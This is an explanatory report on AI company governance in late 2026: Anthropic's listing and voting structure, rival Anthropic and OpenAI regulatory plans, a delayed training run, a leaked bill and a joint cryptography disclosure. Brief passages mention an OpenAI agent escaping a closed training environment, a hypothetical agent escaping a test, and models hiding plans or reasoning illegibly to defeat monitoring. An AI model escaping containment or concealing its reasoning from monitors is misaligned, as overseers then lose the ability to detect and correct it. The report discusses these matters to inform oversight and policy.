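A Delaware company normally changes its charter by a board resolution followed by a shareholder vote. Any class of shares whose rights the change would harm also votes separately. The trust elects most of Anthropic's board and is the only holder of Class T shares, so it could expect to defeat an ordinary amendment aimed at it.

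Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them, presumably through the employees' Class E shares. In the charter in force in early October, loops had found no provision that let other shareholders override the trust, and assumed that any such mechanism was in the trust agreement, which was not public.

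Some way of overriding the trust is defensible, because four or five people who choose their own successors could become careless or foolish, and nobody else could remove them. But the founders and employees are the people the trust exists to supervise, and both groups would own stock that might rise if the trust lost a dispute over a lucrative release.

At OpenAI in 2023, employees reversed the board's decision by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat, and they now also have a formal vote. Requiring their agreement protects the trust against the founders acting alone. Staff who joined Anthropic because they worry about AI might side with the trustees, but it is unknown how they would vote with their savings at stake.

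### What Anthropic told investors

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic's prospectus lists "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" among its risks. Few companies have given such a warning about their product when offering shares to the public.

Anthropic says its directors must balance investors' financial interests, the company's mission and the interests of people its conduct affects, as the law requires of a public benefit corporation (PBC). It does not tell investors that the mission always comes first. In the earlier example, Anthropic's directors could count the $50 billion gain as a reason to release early, but OpenAI's settlement with California forbids its directors to do so.

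Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic will host embedded evaluators but will not slow down on its own, and that any further measures have to apply across the industry. This is consistent with Amodei's September essay, which called for coordination, and with the incentives of the two-company race.

Anthropic's plans for recursive self-improvement are harder to reconcile with that essay, in which Amodei gave such self-improvement as a reason for slowing down. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. Both statements can be sincere, but together they mean that, unless governments or competitors agree to limits, Anthropic intends to pursue the development its chief executive considers most dangerous.

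Mowshowitz also complains that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to bear real costs for safety. A company selling shares has an obvious reason to do that. Still, the prospectus is one of the better guides to what Anthropic plans to do, because false statements in a prospectus carry heavier legal penalties than false statements in an essay.

### What a listing adds

Listed companies must publish audited accounts every year and financial reports every quarter, and disclose certain major events within days. Outsiders learned from Anthropic's filings how much computing power it had agreed to buy, the terms on which its suppliers would lend to it, and how its votes were divided, none of which any AI transparency law had required it to disclose.

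Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in the offering can sue if the prospectus contained an important false statement or a misleading omission. They do not have to prove that Anthropic intended to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can also be liable, unless they investigated with reasonable care. Damages cannot exceed the $93.5 billion the public paid for the shares. By comparison, the maximum penalty for breaking California's AI transparency law is $1 million.

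These rules protect investors, so they cover only what investors would consider important, which includes harm to outsiders only as far as it threatens the company's value. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. If an AI agent escaped from a test and caused $10 million of damage, a $1.5 trillion company might reasonably decide this was too small to matter to shareholders, even if safety researchers found it alarming.

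The listing also made it far easier to sue Anthropic's directors for neglecting their PBC duties. At the $965 billion valuation that Anthropic reached in May 2026, an investor needed a stake of at least $19.3 billion to bring such a suit. The minimum is now $2 million, or about 24,100 shares at the offer price. An investor could claim that Anthropic had sacrificed too much profit, or that it had ignored the people a model might hurt. Either claim would be hard to win because Delaware's standard is lenient toward directors.

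### Pressure from bills, suppliers and staff

The founders' extra votes were meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. A hostile bidder who bought every Class A share would still lose the general vote, so Anthropic hardly faces the takeover threat that Hart and Zingales blame for amoral drift.

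According to Zinner, Anthropic has signed contracts worth roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. At that rate, a year's revenue would fall slightly short of the payments due, before counting other costs such as staff.

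With the money from the listing, Anthropic could afford to hold a model back for several months. It expects to keep about $117 billion from the share sales, and Mowshowitz counts another $131 billion that it already had. Together these would cover the coming year's commitments more than three times over. The $830 billion in commitments due later would be very hard to pay without fast growth, which depends on new models.

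Suppliers also have influence that does not come from votes. Five of the seven companies in the private sale already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which a long delay might cause Anthropic to miss. Broadcom has offered to lend up to $42 billion for chip rent, through notes at 9% interest. The interest is added to the debt rather than paid in cash, so if Anthropic borrowed the full amount and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion. Zinner cautions that such rights do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board in 2023 either, but its job offers helped defeat the directors.

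Every employee can now check the share price at any moment. If delaying a release made the price fall by 5%, someone with $2 million in shares would lose $100,000 on paper, and each founder would lose about $1 billion. Before the listing, a delay would have had a similar effect on the company's value, but nobody would have seen it so quickly. But staff in a listed company can eventually sell their shares and put the money elsewhere. Those who do have less to gain from a hasty release than OpenAI's employees had in 2023, when their wealth depended on a single planned sale.

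### Scholars on founder control

Frazier calls Anthropic's arrangement "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen" and "a gamble of sorts on the character" of five trustees. The founders helped select the first trustees, which he thinks could either preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Ellen Aprill, an emerita law professor at Loyola, doubts that outsiders can judge such structures, because companies do not have to disclose much. She said of OpenAI, where many people sit on both the nonprofit's board and the company's, that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

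Law professors were debating founder control long before AI companies adopted it. Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani defend it because it lets an entrepreneur pursue a vision that investors cannot yet appreciate. Forgoing profit now to avoid a catastrophe later could be an example. Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel object to founder control with no end date, because a founder's judgement may become outdated and a founder who has sold most of his shares bears little of the financial loss his mistakes cause.

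Anthropic fits their description, since the Class F share has no fixed expiry date and the founders plan to give away most of their stock. For the public, though, a small stake has the advantage of giving a founder less reason to risk an early release, even if it doesn't improve his judgement. In the earlier example, early release raised a company's value by 5%. A founder with $20 billion in shares would gain $1 billion from that, while one who had already given away 80% of those shares would gain $200 million.

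Investors in companies with unequal voting rights have done fairly well. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that technology companies that went public since 1980 with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control may not be the cause, because the most promising companies are also best able to insist on it. Share returns also don't measure harm to people outside the company, which matters most here.

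### Who decides at six companies

Most of the leading American AI developers are now under the control of a few people or a nonprofit.

| Company | Who has the deciding votes | How much they control |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | The trust, for most of the board; the seven co-founders, for nearly everything else | Four of seven directors; 50.1% of the general vote |
| **OpenAI** | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation | Appoints and removes every director, with 26% of the shares |
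| **Alphabet** (Google) | Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Just over half of the votes |
| **Meta** | Mark Zuckerberg | About 61% of the votes |
| **Microsoft** | No single holder | One vote per share, and less than a tenth for even the largest investors |
| **SpaceX** (xAI) | Elon Musk | About 79% of the votes |

Meta's figure is from 2024, and SpaceX's is from before it absorbed xAI in February 2026.

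Microsoft is the only one of these companies where ordinary investors could replace the board against its leaders' wishes. Page and Brin must vote together to control Alphabet, since neither has a majority alone. Musk can decide shareholder votes alone at SpaceX, as can Zuckerberg at Meta. Anthropic has an internal check that Meta and SpaceX lack, because its founders cannot dismiss the directors whom the trust elects.

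### Shareholder proposals on AI

Investors in listed companies can put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting. Most proposals are advisory, so a board may ignore one even if it passes. Several proposals in 2023 and 2024 asked for reports on AI. The American trade union federation AFL-CIO asked Apple to disclose how it used AI and what ethical guidelines it followed. The investment firm Arjuna Capital asked Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft to report on the risk of AI-generated misinformation.

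All four proposals failed, but the overall results are misleading where insiders hold most of the votes. At Meta, the proposal received 17% of the vote, and shareholders other than Zuckerberg hold about 39% of the votes. If he voted against it and everyone else voted, about 44% of the other shareholders' votes were in favour (17 divided by 39).

| Company and year | Support reported | Votes outside the controlling holders | Support among other shareholders |
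|---|---|---|---|
| **Apple**, 2024 | 37.5% | 100% | 37.5% |
| **Microsoft**, 2023 | 21% | 100% | 21% |
| **Alphabet**, 2024 | 18% | About 49% | About 37% |
| **Meta**, 2024 | 17% | About 39% | About 44% |

Meta's proposal had the lowest reported support of the four overall, but probably the highest among ordinary investors. Even if all of them had backed it, it would have lost with 39% of the vote. At Anthropic, a proposal that the founders opposed could get at most 49.9%.

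These votes show that a sizeable minority of investors wanted more information about AI. But a report costs very little, and none of the four proposals involved delaying a model, so the votes do not show that investors would accept lower profits for the sake of safety. Holders of most of Apple's and Microsoft's shares declined even to request a report, which gives reason to doubt that equal voting rights alone would make AI companies cautious.

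### Insulation and accountability

Founder control, a trust and non-voting shares all protect a company's leaders from investors who want faster profits. That protection leaves the leaders free to be careful or reckless. If Anthropic's founders and trustees agreed to release a model that most of the public considered too dangerous, the public would have no vote on the decision, and no shareholder vote could stop it.

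Accountability would require that someone outside this circle could demand an explanation and impose a consequence. OpenAI's nonprofit has to answer to two attorneys general for how it pursues its purpose. No charity controls Anthropic, so no official has the same role there. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake, and three of them have spent much of their careers in public service, health or science. But the people they are supposed to protect did not choose them and cannot remove them.

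Anthropic has also put 846.8 million Class N shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, into a Public Benefit Fund. The fund could give a great deal of money to good causes, but Class N shares carry no general votes, so the fund gives the public no say in what Anthropic builds.

Now that Anthropic is listed, a charity or campaign group that buys $2 million of its shares can sue if the directors fail to weigh the interests of people whom the company's models might harm. Even if the group loses, it may obtain internal documents through the lawsuit. But it would be suing as a shareholder, and people who can't afford the shares have no such right.

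## November and December 2026: the companies' rival plans and an early test of disclosure

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei announced that the company had put off training its next model. Later that day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's own plan for limiting superintelligence. Both plans would slow or cap the whole industry, but only Amodei's specifies who would enforce the limits.

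### Amodei's five principles

In September Amodei had asked for embedded evaluators and a slower pace. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law with five elements:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and publicly discloses serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or private organisations they license, must test frontier models.
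3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company waits, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.
5. **Pacing.** An agency can block the training or deployment of a model that reaches a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

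Under the second principle, the government could block a training run, a release or a company's internal use of a model if it presented "an unacceptable risk to the public". In June Amodei had asked only for a veto over deployment. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, considers the new proposal close to a licence to train and the most far-reaching idea in the essay.

Amodei wants a defined administrative process so that officials cannot make arbitrary or secret decisions. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is immature. He still supports the power (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026) because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

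They disagree more about the fifth principle. Amodei had earlier considered limiting the computing power that companies use to make models more capable, but he now prefers capability thresholds because a company can get past one by making its model safer. Lifland prefers the limit on computing power. Inspectors can count chips, but experts can disagree about whether the same test results show that a model is safe enough. Thresholds also suit the companies and their suppliers better, since a cap on computing power would directly reduce demand for chips.

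Unlike Dean Ball, Amodei does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits.

### How much time a waiting period buys

Companies already use AI to write code and filter training data. Amodei's fourth principle targets what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding, and the successor does the same. He thinks AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon.

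A waiting period delays a company's use of each new model to develop the next. The company can keep using its older models for research in the meantime, so progress slows but does not stop. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The AI Futures Project modelled how much each version would delay two milestones, assuming that the waiting period applied to every improvement in a model.

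| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide ranges. Lifland considers the 14-day wait useful practice and wants the legal version to be longer than 90 days.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is much harsher. He had compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. After reading the second essay, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that 85 km/h would have been more accurate than 50. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude will come between the start of recursive self-improvement and extremely capable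 AI, in which case six 14-day waits would total 84 days.

The blogger Manton Reece thinks even a short wait could prevent a runaway loop. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that the wait gives human researchers time to study a model before it contributes to the next one. That argument is a better defence of the policy than the calendar time it saves, but two weeks is short for a serious study and much less than OpenAI has given its outside assessors.

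Anthropic also decides for itself which models "advance the frontier" and so have to wait. A company could release a series of small upgrades and treat none of them as an advance. Under Amodei's proposed law, an agency could define the term and lengthen the wait.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns to predict text, from November to January. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by then (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to projects such as alignment.

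Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. He said the next generation required better alignment and security "than we had at that time" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). This is an unusually direct admission that Anthropic's protections were inadequate for the model it had planned to start training.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, the delay uses up 12% to 23% of the lead over China. But research continued while the training run was delayed. In Lifland's model, the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. If so, the public gains little time, and Anthropic has given up less than six weeks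 of progress.

The company's shares rose 15.9% that day to $106.45, which added about $3.5 billion to the value of each co-founder's stake. The rise weakens the argument that a listed AI company cannot accept even a short delay. It does not show that investors welcomed this one, because a newly listed company's share price moves for many reasons.

Anthropic's prospectus had suggested that the company would not slow down on its own, so the delay is a real but small exception. It also gives Anthropic an answer to Rosenbacke and colleagues, who demand that companies show they have actually stopped something. But Anthropic's managers chose the standard the next model has to meet, and they will decide whether the model meets it. METR's researchers inside the company may be able to report whether the promised security work happened, but they cannot extend the delay.

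### OpenAI's two principles

Altman and Brockman worry that even an AI system that wanted what people want could become so much more capable than people that they could no longer understand or control it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* therefore proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable.

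The second principle is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI had already moved in this direction in September, when it published guidelines for continuing frontier reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run. OpenAI hopes these documents will eventually become safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments about risk that industries such as aviation and nuclear power use, but concedes that making them equally rigorous for AI will be hard.

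The first threshold would depend on monitorability, or whether people can still follow what a model is doing. Many current models write out their reasoning in words, so an employee or another AI system can read it and notice a plan to cheat. That check would fail if models began to reason in ways that people could not read, or learned to hide their plans. Monitorability is a sensible place to start because people have to notice a problem before they can correct it. But it only helps if the company looks, and OpenAI had not been watching its reinforcement learning runs.

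In September, OpenAI temporarily halted the training and testing of its strongest models after an agent escaped from a closed training environment. The company said the halt came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). It wants shared rules so that careful developers do not fall behind.

### What perplexity measures

OpenAI proposes to track capability with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that gives the correct next word a probability of 100% has a perplexity of 1 on that word, and one that splits its probability evenly between the correct word and one other has a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and models that predict text better tend to be more capable in general.

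In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's internal scores as a first step towards a measure that all developers could share. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, OpenAI's best models now score below 0.8, and the company expects its next step to reach 0.68 to 0.70. Perplexity cannot fall below 1, so these figures are its logarithm, which researchers call loss. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the uncertainty in GPT-4's predictions was equivalent to a choice among about 2.5 equally likely options, and the next step would reduce that to about two.

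Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that publishing the scores would show competitors where the company stood. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR researcher, posting as Tenobrus, who was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than computing power alone. Perplexity would reflect much of the progress from better training methods, which the draft treaty's limits on computing power do not capture.

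Comparing companies is harder because the scores depend on the text being predicted. Code, for example, is more predictable than a novel. OpenAI measured its models on its own code, which rivals cannot see. If every company used a public text instead, one of them could train on it, deliberately or by accident, and its model would then predict that text unusually well without being more capable.

The unit in which loss is measured also matters, because models divide text into pieces called tokens, and each company divides it differently. Suppose model A has a loss of 1.0 per token and its tokens average four characters, while model B has a loss of 0.8 per token and its tokens average three. A predicts the text better, because its loss per character is 0.25 and B's is 0.27, even though B has the lower loss per token.

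Small errors would matter because the improvement from GPT-4 to a score of 0.8 is only 0.11. A discrepancy of 0.02 between two companies' methods would be nearly a fifth of that. An independent body could largely solve these problems by keeping a secret test text, running every company's models on it and reporting the loss per character.

Even a perfect measurement would not show how dangerous a model is, because OpenAI takes these scores before the training that teaches a model to reason and use tools. Two models with the same score could end up with very different hacking skills. The limit would also need frequent review. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculated from OpenAI's data that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

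### Who would enforce each plan

| | Amodei's plan | OpenAI's plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Who sets the limit** | Lawmakers, with a qualified agency setting the details | Frontier developers, by agreement; society decides how far AI may surpass people |
| **Who measures** | Agencies or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators | Not specified, though the measure could be perplexity |
| **Who enforces** | An agency that can stop a release or a training run | Not specified |
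| **Wait before a new model does AI research** | 60 to 90 days at first | None |
| **What binds foreign companies** | Their own countries' laws, if those countries adopt similar rules | Only their own agreement |

OpenAI's plan also gives no number for the first limit. Stephen Downes, who had also criticised OpenAI's 2023 plan, thought this made the proposal empty. In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), he calls it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

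That is too dismissive of the monitorability test, which could become a firm limit if someone defined it and had the power to apply it. But the plan asks society to decide how far AI should surpass people without explaining how society would make that decision. In 2023 Altman and Brockman at least wanted an international authority with inspectors. An agreement among developers to cap their models' abilities could also break American competition law unless the government approved it or set the cap itself.

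Amodei's plan provides for an enforcer, but none exists in practice. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation for 2027. Any bill would still need the signature of Donald Trump, who had told the companies two months earlier to police themselves, or enough votes to override his veto.

Neither plan would bind a Chinese company that rejected it. Amodei hopes to slow Chinese developers by restricting their access to chips, and Mowshowitz supports three export-control bills for this purpose. These restrictions might let American companies spend a few months on safety without losing their lead. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than any American lead, and will therefore probably require a deal with China. He wants the United States to pause AI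 research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate.

The disagreement is about how difficult alignment is. Domestic rules and chip controls could provide much of the time needed if alignment takes another year or two of work, as Amodei hopes, but not if it takes ten years.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

Amodei wrote in his essay that any federal law should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could usually pass stricter rules. Six weeks earlier, Politico had published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had given to congressional offices. The bill would have overridden some state AI laws.

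According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

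California uses similar figures to decide which risks a company must write about, while Anthropic's draft used them to decide when the government could act. The word "imminent" made the draft's standard hard to meet. In the earlier example, a 1% chance of $20 trillion in damage has an expected cost of $200 billion, 200 times the draft's figure, but a company could argue that damage with a 1% chance of happening is not imminent.

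Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He thinks the draft might even have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release, and that passing it could have prevented stronger regulation later.

Anthropic at first defended the draft, and a spokesperson called its contents "sensible policies". Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, said the draft put an existing proposal into legislative language and left out newer ideas such as pacing. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft still showed lawmakers how little Anthropic would accept. On 20 October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety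 bill after a safety backlash* that the company would revise it.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, Amodei said on 7 December that some congressional offices had requested the text, that he had not read it and that his team had gone beyond its task. He acknowledged mistakes in the process. His account is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier defence of the text, although a busy chief executive may well not read every draft. It also means that members of Congress received a proposal in Anthropic's name that was weaker than the one Amodei later published, and outsiders could compare the two only because someone leaked the first.

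### A discovery that affected everyone

On 5 December, the two companies said in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography protects bank payments, private messages and software updates worldwide by relying on mathematical problems that take too long to solve without a secret key.

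The two companies had told the US government first. In their public statement, they named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own adoption of those standards to the first half of 2027.

Three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency (NSA) had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same move. American officials had also briefed Britain. The Record (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* that Britain's cybersecurity agency considered the discovery new and valid, confirmed that it concerned algorithms in current use and saw no immediate threat. A government that neither Washington nor the companies had briefed would have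 known only what was in the public statement, and could not have told which of its systems to replace first.

Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) describes a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause in their statement, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

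### The case for keeping the details secret

Security researchers normally report a flaw to the people who can fix it before they tell the public. A software company may repair a program within days, but replacing a cryptographic algorithm can take years because it is built into banks' systems, cars and medical devices. Naming a weak algorithm early would let attackers use their own AI models to look for the flaw. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore had good reasons to withhold their methods, and probably also the names of the algorithms for a time.

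Secrecy protects people only until someone else makes the same discovery. Two companies had found weaknesses separately, though not necessarily the same ones. If Chinese models are 6 to 12 months behind, as Amodei estimates, their developers might be able to find similar weaknesses between June and December 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to have moved to safer standards by then, but a hospital that does not know whether its equipment is affected may not have started. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

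The choice of whom to tell first also matters, because the NSA both protects American networks and breaks foreign codes, and the same information could help it do either. In 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted British hospitals using a Windows flaw that the NSA had reportedly found and kept for its own use until someone stole it. There is no evidence that the agency intends to exploit the new weaknesses, but foreign governments still have reason to want to hear about them from someone other than an American intelligence service.

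Managers at two companies decided what to disclose and to whom, and the US government decided which allies to brief. Britain's confirmation was valuable because the public did not have to rely entirely on the companies or the US government. Nobody representing internet users in the rest of the world had a say. The discovery probably did not count as a critical safety incident under California's law, since nobody was hurt and nothing suggests that the models deceived their developers.

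No outsider could have reversed the discovery, but a public authority could have required the companies to warn more of the people at risk. Amodei's first principle would help a little, because it would make companies assess the risks of models they use internally, but it would not by itself require anyone to warn a foreign government.

Uncertainty about the research also caused harm. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048...* (2026) reported that Bitcoin's price fell sharply, although the Financial Times had found that the research did not break RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance. Anyone who knew the details beforehand could have profited from the fall.

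The companies could have made themselves more accountable without helping attackers. They could have briefed the cybersecurity agencies of many countries at the same time and announced a date by which they would name the algorithms. They could also have published a cryptographic fingerprint of the document containing their findings. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the full text, and it reveals nothing about the contents. Once the companies released the document, anyone could have recomputed the code to confirm that they had not changed their account of what they knew in December 2026.
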